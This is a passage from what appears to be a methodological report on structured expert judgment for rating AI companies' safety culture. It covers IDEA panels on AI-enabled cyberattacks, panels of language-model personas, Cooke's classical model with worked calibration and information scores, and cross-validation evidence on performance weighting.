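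The organiser then needs to put the ranges on the same footing. A common method is to stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion to the stated confidence. If L is the lowest value, H the highest, B the best guess, C the stated confidence and S the level that the organiser wants, the new limits are:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (H − B) × S/C

For a company that has published no staff survey, an IDEA panel could estimate what percentage of the staff would agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Suppose one expert answers 40 to 70, with a best guess of 60 and 60% confidence, and another answers 35 to 75, with the same best guess and 90% confidence. Widening the first range proportionally to 90% confidence gives 30 to 75, so the first expert is slightly less certain than the second, despite giving a narrower range. This proportional rule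 is only a convenience, since uncertainty need not grow linearly with confidence, but it is better than comparing the raw ranges.

In this format, experts would state their uncertainty, which the current letter grades leave out. The question also has a true answer, even if no one outside the company ever learns it, whereas a "B for culture" is defined only by the grading sheet.

### Two panels on AI-enabled cyberattacks

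Researchers led by SaferAI have run two IDEA panels on how AI might help criminals. Neither was about company culture, but both show how well the method works when experts must use public evidence to judge something they cannot observe.

In the first panel, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts for the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. The experts started from 25% for criminals without AI. They then considered five exercises from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking problems. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the criminals' language model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise it.

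The researchers invited twenty people, and seven completed all the questions. They later excluded the answers of two who had misread the question. Overall, the experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the language models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

To keep the discussions manageable, the researchers had divided the experts into two groups with identical material. The groups drew different conclusions. Members of group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so that a model able to solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. Those in group B thought that real malware development is much messier than an isolated exercise, so solving exercises showed little. The published estimates for the fourth exercise, which come from five experts, show the effect of the discussions:

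| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between group averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Members of each group moved closer together, while the two groups moved further apart. With only group A, the researchers could have reported near-agreement on about 58%, and with only group B, perfect agreement on 33%. Five people are far too few for a statistical conclusion, but the example shows that agreement within a panel can depend on which argument happened to persuade its members. If a single panel agreed on a grade for Anthropic or xAI, readers would not know whether another panel would have agreed on a different one.

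Discussion also did some good. On the easiest exercise, one expert first estimated 75% while everyone else was between 25% and 35%, then lowered the estimate to 30% after the discussion. Murray and colleagues list several limits of their study: the small sample, the short time for thought, and the order of the exercises from easy to hard, which some participants felt had pushed their estimates upwards. The experts had also made different assumptions about how strong the company's defences were and whether the model had to solve an exercise every time or only once. Experts on a culture panel would make similarly different assumptions if the organiser did not specify, for example, whether "staff" includes contractors.

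The second panel was slower and more thorough. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. The experts considered a ransomware attack on a small business, which the researchers had broken down into ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each stage. Each factor had five levels of AI ability, so an expert could have to make 50 estimates per round, each with a range and written reasons. The experts made both rounds of estimates in their own time and met online in between for a discussion led by experienced forecasters.

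Experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the imagined AI became more capable. The researchers point out that this could be an effect of the scale, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. Letter grades are also limited to a fixed range. Reviewers who know nothing about a company still have to choose a grade between F and A+, so their grades cannot differ by much.

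Murray and colleagues also checked whether the experts' stated uncertainty made sense. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers correlated the width of the ranges with the distance between the best guess and the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts tended to widen their ranges when their guesses were far from the average, and others hardly did. A low correlation does not prove an expert wrong, because the group average may be further from the truth. Some answers also showed signs of inattention or fatigue. One expert gave a value three times lower than the starting figure for criminals without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

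The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, because AI risk modelling is a young science and their method has limitations. They had to rely on subjective estimates, since no objective data link an AI system's benchmark score to the harm it makes possible. They also had human experts estimate only one of their nine attack scenarios, because the work takes weeks or months. A full IDEA panel on AI companies would be a similar burden. With four numbers for each of 54 grades (nine companies in six domains), a reviewer would have to supply 216 numbers per round.

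### Panels of language models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 specialists, who thought that few people have deep knowledge of both AI and a given risk. They therefore discussed using skilled general forecasters instead, or language models that play the part of experts. Some participants distrusted the models because there was so little evidence that they work, but there was strong interest in finding out whether they do.

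Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, have gone furthest in testing the idea. Their panel is five copies of a language model, each with a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another copy acts as mediator, summarising the answers between rounds. Such a panel is cheap and can be rerun whenever the evidence changes.

To test the panel's accuracy, they used published results of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time, showed the panel the others, and had it estimate the missing one. The estimates of the two strongest models correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the visible results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panel's uncertainty ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending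 on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, and the panel's skill disappeared. On Cybench, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The correlation can be negative because hiding a high result lowers the average of the others, so a panel that guesses close to that average will tend to guess low when the truth is high. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, while descriptions of the benchmarks added little. All of these accuracy tests used a single round, so they are evidence about the models' knowledge, not the benefits of Delphi feedback.

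Comparisons with human panels are harder to interpret. On the malware question, a panel of GPT-5.1 copies came within 5 points of human group A on average, but the two human groups were 16.6 points apart, so the panel could not be close to both. Human experts in an older study of sea-level rise estimated that melting ice sheets would contribute about 120 mm by 2050 in the warmer scenario, while the language models' estimate was about 65 mm. Murray and colleagues ran a panel of simulated experts alongside their human one and found that the two agreed well on probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

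Language models also show unusually clearly how a panel can agree without providing independent evidence. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and only 0.5 points after feedback. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 points afterwards. Agreement among five personas on one model therefore largely reflects the model they share. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round spread and differences between models to measure uncertainty, rather than the final spread.

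If models differ in quality, an organiser could give the better ones more influence. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's performance weighting to do this, using a simpler score than Cooke's. They used two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions and set aside a fifth of each for calibration. A model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. A model that assigns 90% probability to the correct answer on nine questions and 0.1% on a tenth scores 0.46, about half its score without that mistake.

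With three strong models, performance weights barely changed accuracy on the easier questions (94.0%, against 93.9% with equal weights) and raised it modestly on the harder ones (88.0% against 86.0%). With seven models of mixed quality, they raised accuracy on the harder questions from 83.8% to 87.8%, though the best single model did just as well. The gains were largest when Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics to a panel of three real models. Accuracy on economics questions was then 89% with performance weights and 67% with equal weights. Zheng and Zhang warn that the weights may be misleading if the calibration questions do not resemble the target questions.

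This is a serious problem for safety culture because no company's culture has a known score to serve as a reference point, whereas a panel estimating a hidden benchmark result can see the true results of many similar AI agents. Agents' names were very useful in the benchmark tests because many people have measured what those agents can do, but companies' names could do harm by bringing to mind their reputations, much of which come from their own publications. A panel of Claude or GPT models would also be grading the companies that trained them. Lorenz and Fritz present their tests as conditions that any reliable estimator must meet, so failing them would disqualify a panel, but passing them would not prove it right.

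### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between experts who grade separately rules out some explanations for a grade. If seven reviewers independently give a company a D, the grade is unlikely to be an accident of who was on the panel. If two reviewers read the same evidence and one gives the company a B while the other gives it an F, either they mean different things by the letters or at least one has misjudged the company. A panel whose first-round grades vary widely has not measured anything well, and its organisers should find out why before they publish an average.

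Whether agreement also makes a grade likely to be true depends on where the experts got their information. Suppose seven experts have to decide which of two companies has the better safety culture, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If they form their views independently, the majority is right about 87% of the time. They all agree only about 8% of the time, but when they do, they are right 99.7% of the time. If they instead all adopt the conclusion of the same newspaper investigation, which has a 70% chance of being right, they will always agree but will be right only 70% of the time.

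An outsider usually does not know whether the experts judged independently or relied on one source. Suppose that both seem equally likely beforehand, and the panel is unanimous. Unanimity is rare among independent experts and certain among those who rely on one source, so it is a strong sign of a shared source. The chance that the panel is right is then about 72%, barely better than for a single expert.

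Panels on AI companies are probably closer to the case where experts share a source, because the reviewers of the AI Safety Index all work from a file that the Institute's staff prepared. A second round would not have corrected the mistake that the IAEA's advisers made about Chernobyl, because they lacked information about the reactor.

More varied evidence would help more than additional rounds. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point that there is more reason to believe mathematical models of risk when models with different assumptions give similar results. For safety culture, an organiser could give one panel the companies' published documents and a separate panel interviews with former employees. If both panels ranked the companies in the same order, polished writing would be a much less plausible explanation for the ranking. The interviews would have their own biases, since former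 employees who agree to talk are unlikely to be typical of a company's staff.

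## How Cooke's classical model scores and weights experts

The classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology published in 1991, weights experts by how accurately they describe their own uncertainty on calibration questions. It does not weight them by how much they agree, because agreement is weak evidence if they all rely on the same source. The model is named after classical statistics because it scores an expert much as a statistician tests a hypothesis.

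### Agreeing on a method

Cooke's model aims for rational consensus, in which everyone involved agrees on a method before knowing its result and then accepts the result as the group's answer, without having to adopt it as a personal belief. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) distinguishes this from three other goals. The first is agreement among the experts themselves, which scientists reach by doing science and a panel cannot produce for them. The second is a census, which describes the range of opinion in a field and so gives little weight to an expert whose view few colleagues share. The third is political consensus, which gives equal influence to the interest groups that the experts represent.

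Cooke sets four conditions for such a method:

- Accountability: reviewers can see all the data, including the experts' names and answers, and can reproduce the results.
- Empirical control: the analyst checks the experts' numerical answers against known facts.
- Neutrality: the method encourages experts to state their true opinions and does not bias the result.
- Fairness: nobody judges the experts before scoring their answers.

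People who dislike the result cannot reject it on that ground alone and have to name another condition of good science that the method violates. In practice, analysts publish the experts' names and the answers without revealing who gave which answer. A panel on AI companies could do the same, which might reassure experts who hope to work for one of the companies. The AI Safety Index only partly meets the first condition, because its grades are confidential, and does not meet the second, because it has no calibration questions.

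### The calibration score

Experts answer each question with three numbers, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who answers 10, 30 and 60 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 10, an even chance that it is below 30, and a 5% chance that it is above 60. All experts use the same percentiles so that the analyst can score them the same way, whereas experts in the IDEA protocol choose their own level of confidence. Cooke originally recommended that a facilitator interview each expert in person. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports that later studies have also used workshops and video calls.

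The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins: below the 5th percentile, between the 5th and the 50th, between the 50th and the 95th, and above the 95th. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into these bins in the shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts the shares s in which they actually fell and calculates

T = 2M × Σ s × ln(s/p)

where M is the number of calibration questions, the sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart.

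The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so a high score is good. The chi-square distribution is only an approximation, and a poor one for ten questions. The approximation also assumes that the questions are independent, which is often implausible, as Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

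### The information score and the weights

Calibration alone would reward caution. An expert who always gives enormous ranges, with percentiles in the right places, could be well calibrated and of no use to anyone. The model therefore also scores how concentrated the expert's answers are. For one question, the information score is

I = Σ p × ln(p/r)

where r is the share of the question's whole range that each bin covers. The whole range is the smallest interval that contains all the experts' percentiles and, if known, the true value, usually with 10% added at each end. For percentages, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. An expert's information score is the average over the questions.

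The information score measures how far an expert's answer is from treating all values as equally likely, which is not quite the same as how narrow the answer is. On a scale from 0 to 100, an answer with 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Halving the range to (40, 50, 60) raises the score to about 1.15. But (15, 17, 75) also scores about 1.15, although its outer percentiles are 60 points apart, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the other experts, since one extreme answer widens the range used to score everyone and so raises the others' scores.

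An expert's unadjusted weight is

calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off

The analyst divides each expert's weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. To answer a target question, the analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin and takes the weighted average of the distributions. Cooke calls this average the "decision maker", although it is a calculated distribution rather than a person.

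Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three ways to choose the cut-off. The analyst can use a fixed threshold, typically 0.05 or 0.01, or set the cut-off low enough that every expert gets some weight. The analyst can also optimise it by scoring the combined judgment that each cut-off produces on the calibration questions, as if it were another expert, and choosing the cut-off with the highest product of calibration and information. Optimising typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert got all the weight.

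A computer could instead search for the weights that make the combination score best. Cooke and Goossens tried this and found that the weights generally did not reflect how well the individual experts had done. In their panel on the Dutch property market, the first and third portfolio managers together would have scored higher than the first alone or the first and second together. But the third was worse calibrated than the second (0.02 against 0.15), so no cut-off could include the third and leave out the second. Using a cut-off gives up some performance so that experts can see why they got their weights.

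### Three experts and ten questions

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, answer ten calibration questions. Their information scores are 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | True values in each bin | T | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.497 | 0.51 |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.473 | 0.49 |
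| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0 |

For C, the two outer bins each contribute 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.538 to the sum, and the two middle bins each contribute 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.162. The total is 0.751, and multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 15.01.

C gave the narrowest ranges and sounded the most certain, but six of the ten true values fell outside C's 90% ranges. A well-calibrated expert would miss six or more only about 1.5 times in 10,000. The cut-off hardly matters, because without it C would still get less than half a percent of the weight. To match A, C would need an information score of about 275. Hanea and Nane found no information score above 3.81 among 322 experts in older studies. Cooke designed the model so that confidence can't make up for poor calibration, since only calibration scores can differ by many orders of magnitude.

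Poor calibration is common. In those older studies, 73% of the experts scored below 0.05. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) found the same share among 530 experts in 49 later studies. But the share of experts who look acceptable depends on the test. On two other standard tests, which are less sensitive to true values in the outer bins, 58% and 62% of the same experts scored above 0.05. An expert who loses all influence under Cooke's rule might well keep some under another reasonable rule.

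An expert who loses all influence may still know a lot. The model does not score how close an expert's median is to the truth, so C's medians could be the best of the three. In the property panel, the model's combination was better calibrated than the equal-weight average, but the equal-weight medians were slightly closer to the rents the analysts later observed. On a panel about AI companies, C might be a former employee who knows a company well but is too sure of the details. Practice questions with feedback before the scoring would give such an expert a chance to widen their ranges.

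Hanea and Nane argue that experts with zero weight still contribute, because their answers help set the range of possible values. In a study of melting ice sheets, removing one such expert from the panel entirely lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3, but a difference of that size means little with so few questions.

The scores of A and B show why. In Hanea and Nane's version of the example, the two experts gave the same 5th and 95th percentiles for every question and differed only in four medians, which B got exactly right. The model counts a true value that equals the median in the lower bin, so B's perfect guesses made the bin counts uneven and lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.39. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect match would require half a true value in each outer bin. The most likely result for a perfectly calibrated expert,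 five true values in each middle bin and none outside, scores only 0.55.

Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading the difference between 0.83 and 0.39 as evidence that A is much better calibrated than B. This caution does not apply to C, whose score is far below 0.05. Cooke agrees that ten questions can reveal only gross differences, but considers this an acceptable compromise because panels usually contain such differences and more questions would burden the experts.

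The weights still use the exact scores. If A and B had the same information score, A would get 68% of the weight and B 32%, so a difference that probably means nothing would give A about twice B's influence. The model is much better at identifying experts like C than at dividing influence among the rest.

### Restating culture as a quantity

The percentile method needs numerical quantities, so it cannot score a letter grade. Cooke also proposed a version for events that either happen or don't, but Hanea and Nane report that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more calibration questions.

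Cooke and Goossens explain that the model suits questions that researchers could answer by measurement in principle but not in practice. One example is how toxic a substance is to people. Testing this directly would be unethical, but experts can draw on measurements from other species. The speed of light does not need an expert panel because physicists have measured it, and a panel could not determine the inclinations of a god because there are no experts on the subject. Grading a company's culture seems similar to the question about the god. To make it more like the question about toxicity, the organiser has to replace the grade with something that people could observe in principle.

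One candidate is the number of people, out of 100 safety staff at a company, who would say that they could delay a launch if a trusted outsider asked them in confidence. Nobody may ever ask them, but the model requires known answers only for the calibration questions. Suppose that the three experts from the example answer as follows for one company:

| Expert | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
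|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 78 | 82 | 86 |

With the weights from the calibration questions, the combined median is 37, and there is a 70% chance that fewer than half the staff would say yes. With equal weights, the median is 52 and the chance is 48%. Whether the panel thinks most safety staff feel able to delay a launch therefore depends on how much weight C gets.

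A's range is very wide, perhaps because A knows little about this company. For such cases, Cooke's model has a variant called item weights, which uses the information score for the individual question instead of the average. B's weight then rises from 0.49 to 0.64 and A's falls to 0.36. This lets experts reduce their own influence on questions they know less about, provided they can tell which those are.

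When culture is restated in this way, all the experts mean the same thing by "40 out of 100", whereas they can mean different things by the same letter grade. The panel also only has to estimate a fact, and readers can decide for themselves whether 40 is good enough.

But the number covers only one sign of safety culture, the power to stop work, and it measures what staff believe about that power. At a company where nobody has ever tried to delay a launch, staff may sincerely believe that they could and be wrong. Managers could also raise the number by telling everyone that they have the power, without ever intending to honour it. Leadership, speaking up and learning from incidents would each need their own quantities. Anyone who wanted an overall verdict would have to decide how much each counts, which brings back some of the discretion that the Index gives its reviewers.

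The wording should also make clear, for example, whether a delay of one day is enough and whether a manager has to approve it. Hanea and Nane recommend a trial run with one or two specialists, who then cannot serve on the panel. They also warn about small counts. If an expert's median is one person, the only lower whole number for the 5th percentile is zero, which would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of people. Some AI companies may have far fewer than 100 safety staff, and experts may expect hardly any of them to say yes. Asking for a percentage helps only partly, because experts who expect an extreme percentage tend to give 0% or 100% as an outer percentile, and the analyst then has to adjust their answers.

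The classical model has rarely been used for questions about safety culture. Cooke and Goossens list panels on subjects including volcanoes, dams, nuclear accidents, food poisoning and falls from ladders, but none on an organisation's culture. It is therefore an open question whether experts who score well on calibration questions also judge culture well, and tests on past panels can give only indirect evidence.

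### Whether the score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts can maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. Calleo cites critics of the classical model who object that its calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. If they are right, an expert could gain influence by giving dishonest answers, which would violate Cooke's condition of neutrality.

In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) first reply that a scoring rule can reward honesty without rewarding quality. Most proper scoring rules score each question separately. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 coin tosses. Under these rules, the expert gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that the forecasts were badly wrong.

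Nane and Cooke's second example has two forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%. The Brier score, a popular proper rule in which lower is better, is 0.34 for the first forecaster and 0.18 for the second. Nane and Cooke consider this a fault in the rule because the second forecaster's probabilities are very inaccurate.

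The example is less one-sided than they suggest. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50% would make the wrong choice on 25% of days with the first forecaster and on only 1% with the second. The second forecaster is worse only for people who need accurate probabilities, such as an insurer setting a price. If a panel reports a 70% chance that fewer than half the staff could delay a launch, some readers will need that probability to be accurate, while others will only need to know which side of a threshold it falls on.

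Nane and Cooke also reply that critics should look at the whole weight instead of the calibration score alone. They cite a proof that this weight, calibration times information with a cut-off, is strictly proper in the long run, as the number of questions grows. The proof assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent, and ten questions are too few to count as the long run.

The proof also concerns probabilities averaged over all the questions, so it does not rule out an expert being dishonest on every one. Suppose the ten calibration questions ask for percentages and none of the true values is extreme. An expert who knows nothing about them could answer (1, 98, 99) four times, which puts the true value in the second bin, and (1, 2, 99) four times, which puts it in the third. Answering (97, 98, 99) once and (1, 2, 3) once puts one true value in each outer bin. The calibration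 score is then 0.83, the same as A's, and the information score is about 1.9. This expert would get about 62% of the weight alongside A, B and C, and could then answer the target questions however they liked.

These answers would be so absurd that a facilitator who asked for reasons would notice during the interview, and reviewers would notice once the analyst published the data. Accountability therefore protects the panel from this trick better than the scoring rule does. Less blatant versions would be harder to spot, particularly if experts can tell which questions are for calibration. The organiser can make the calibration questions harder to identify by mixing them with the target questions and including some whose answers nobody knows yet.

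The analyst's choices can also undermine the incentive to be honest. Cooke notes that the scoring rule is no longer strictly proper if the analyst lowers the cut-off after seeing the scores so that every expert gets some weight. An organiser who wants to give every expert some weight should announce that before the first interview.

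## Tests of performance weighting on past panels

Performance weighting is worth the effort only if experts who do well on calibration questions also do well on target questions. Researchers can rarely check this directly. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that analysts later observed the answers to target questions in only two of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens had reviewed. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from an indirect test, in which researchers derive weights from some of a panel's calibration questions and check how well they work on the rest.

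### The panels in the Delft database

In 2008, Cooke and Goossens released the data from their 45 panels as the Delft database, which lets other researchers try different weights on the same experts. Those panels had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 calibration questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) added 33 panels run between 2006 and March 2015 for clients such as the British government and the European Commission. The newer panels vary less, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions, usually ten.

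One of the 33 panels estimated how much harm invasive species had done in the Great Lakes after a new seaway let in ocean-going ships. Some of its target questions had no observable answer, such as how much fish commercial boats would have landed in 2006 if ships had never brought the species. The calibration questions asked for the actual figures for 2006, which US government agencies published only after the interviews. The nine experts' calibration scores ranged from about two billionths to 0.45, and two experts got all the weight. On the calibration questions, the performance-weighted combination scored 0.93 for calibration and the equal-weight combination scored 0.04. The weights made less difference to the final answers. Both combinations gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight 90% ranges were about a third wider on average.

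Such poor scores are common. In these 33 panels from older studies, 73% of the 322 experts scored below 0.05. In their 2018 review, Colson and Cooke add that more than half scored below 0.005 and about a third below 0.0001. In about a fifth of the panels, nobody scored above 0.05.

### Splitting the calibration questions

When tested on the same questions that set the weights, performance weighting had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 panels. Its score was typically 3.4 times as high (the geometric mean across panels). But this in-sample comparison favors performance weighting, because experts who were lucky on those questions get more weight, and their luck then raises the performance-weighted score.

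Cross-validation avoids this by calculating the weights from some of the calibration questions (the training set) and scoring the resulting combination on the rest (the test set). With ten calibration questions, the training set might have eight and the test set two. There are 45 ways to choose the two, and the researcher averages the results over all of them.

Both sets are uncomfortably small. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) simulated a badly overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. This expert has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one on ten questions, and a 24% chance on five. So a small training set often gives weight to poorly calibrated experts.

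A small test set gives very crude scores. With two test questions, a combination gets a calibration score of 0.94 if both true values fall inside its 90% ranges, one above its median and one below. If one value falls outside its range, the score drops to 0.19.

The weights can also change completely with the choice of training questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a panel on ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, which allow 560 possible training sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight under at least one training set, and seven of them received all the weight under some sets and none under others. The researchers conclude that cross-validation can support performance weighting as a method but not the particular weights in any one panel.

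### Results on the held-back questions

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask how the model performs on new questions. In 2008 he left out one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance.

Cooke argued convincingly that leaving out single questions is unfair to performance weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the omitted tail. Leaving out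 a head has the opposite effect, so the combined forecast always leans away from the omitted result.

Later researchers held back more questions. For 13 panels with at least 16 calibration questions each, Cooke split the questions in half and used each half to predict the other, which gave 26 comparisons. In 2014 Justin Eggstaff and colleagues published a much larger test that used every possible split of the questions in 62 panels. Colson and Cooke did the same with their 33 panels but based their main result on splits with 80% of the questions in the training set. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi then extended this to 49 panels, including the 33.

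| Test | Questions in the training set | Comparisons | Performance weighting ahead | Typical ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | All but one | 14 | 9 (64%) | – |
| Cooke | Half | 26 | 20 (77%) | – |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible number | 62 | 45 (73%) | More than 2 |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% | 33 | 26 (79%) | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% | 49 | 42 (86%) | 1.63 |

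If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would be ahead in 26 or more of 33 panels only about one time in a thousand. But its advantage was much smaller out of sample than in-sample, with the typical ratio of its score to the equal-weight score falling from 3.4 to 1.44. The ratio also varied widely between panels. It was more than 7 in one panel and less than 0.5 in another.

The result depends partly on the size of the training set. When the training set held 20% to 40% of the questions, performance weighting was ahead in only 19 or 20 of the 33 panels, which is not statistically significant. Colson and Cooke preferred 80% because the weights are then more stable and closer to those the panel would use. But in 2013 Cooke had recommended training on fewer than half of the questions, partly because large training sets bring back some of the bias in Clemen's test. Performance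 weighting had the higher typical score at every size Colson and Cooke tried, so the choice of size affects the strength of the evidence more than its direction.

Performance weighting did better across the 49 panels than the first 33 would suggest. If the results for those 33 did not change, it was ahead in all 16 of the added panels, which would happen only about 2% of the time at the earlier success rate of 79%. Perhaps the newer panels suited the method better. Cooke took part in three of the five tests, and he has an interest in his own model's success. But the data are public, and Eggstaff's team, which did not include him, reached a similar result.

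In the 33 panels, the best predictor of performance weighting's advantage on the test questions was the calibration score of the panel's best expert, with a correlation of 0.50. The number of calibration questions was practically unrelated to the advantage. Where the best expert scored below 0.05, the typical ratio was only 1.14, so an organiser gains little from weighting a panel that has no good experts.

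### Narrower ranges and better guesses

Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting on information but lower on calibration. In the 49 panels, the average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43 with performance weighting and 0.54 with equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.56 on two test questions, so equal weighting came close to the ideal. Performance weighting still had the higher combined score because its information score was much higher, about double in the 33 panels. Cooke and colleagues point out that doubling this score roughly halves the width of the 90% ranges.

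Suppose an equal-weight panel estimates that between 10% and 80% of a company's safety staff believe they could delay a launch. Performance weighting might narrow this to between 30% and 65%. The narrower range would help a regulator who has to act if the share is below 25%, though it is also slightly more likely to miss the true share. Someone who only wants to describe accurately how little outsiders know has less reason to use performance weights.

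Cooke and colleagues also tested best guesses, which the classical model does not score. Their benchmark was the plain average of the experts' medians. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of their medians was 533, because a few high answers can pull up an average. The median of the experts' combined distributions was close to 200 with either kind of weighting.

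Across 570 such estimates, the benchmark's errors were typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted medians and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight medians. The researchers describe these as error reductions of 65% and 46%, but the ratios correspond to reductions of 39% and 32%. Dividing one ratio by the other shows that the performance-weighted medians had errors about 12% smaller than the equal-weight ones, and even this figure is in-sample.

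So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, which requires no calibration questions. Some may also come from the choice of benchmark. Delphi panels use the median of the experts' answers, which may already be better than the average. Eggstaff's team did compare medians on held-back questions and found the performance-weighted median closer to the truth in 74% of cases.

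Hemming and colleagues added performance weights to the IDEA protocol. They found that the weights could improve a panel's judgements but were not guaranteed to.

### Whether skill is stable

Differences in experts' scores could come from passing distractions or from questions that happened to suit some of them. If so, the experts who scored highest on the calibration questions would have no advantage on the target questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each calibration question among invented experts, so that each invented expert had a mixture of real people's answers. They did this 1,000 times per panel. If the real experts had differed only by chance from question to question, their scores should have looked like those of the invented experts.

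In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions. Chance would produce only two or three such panels. The lowest scores in the real panels were also lower than shuffling could explain. Some experts consistently gave better ranges than others. The researchers estimate that the differences might still be due to chance in about a fifth of panels.

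This is strong evidence that skill is stable across questions in one interview. It does not show that skill lasts beyond the interview, because an expert who was tired or hurried throughout would also perform consistently badly. The questions within a panel also covered similar subjects, and the same analysts wrote them.

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence over longer periods. The US intelligence community's research agency ran one for several years, with thousands of volunteers forecasting current events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, selected the top 2% of its forecasters and called them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that they stayed highly accurate in the following years instead of falling back towards the average. The project had also put them in elite teams, which may have helped. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*,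 accept that some people forecast better than others but point out that the questions were mostly about politics and the news. The best forecasters may simply have known more about current affairs.

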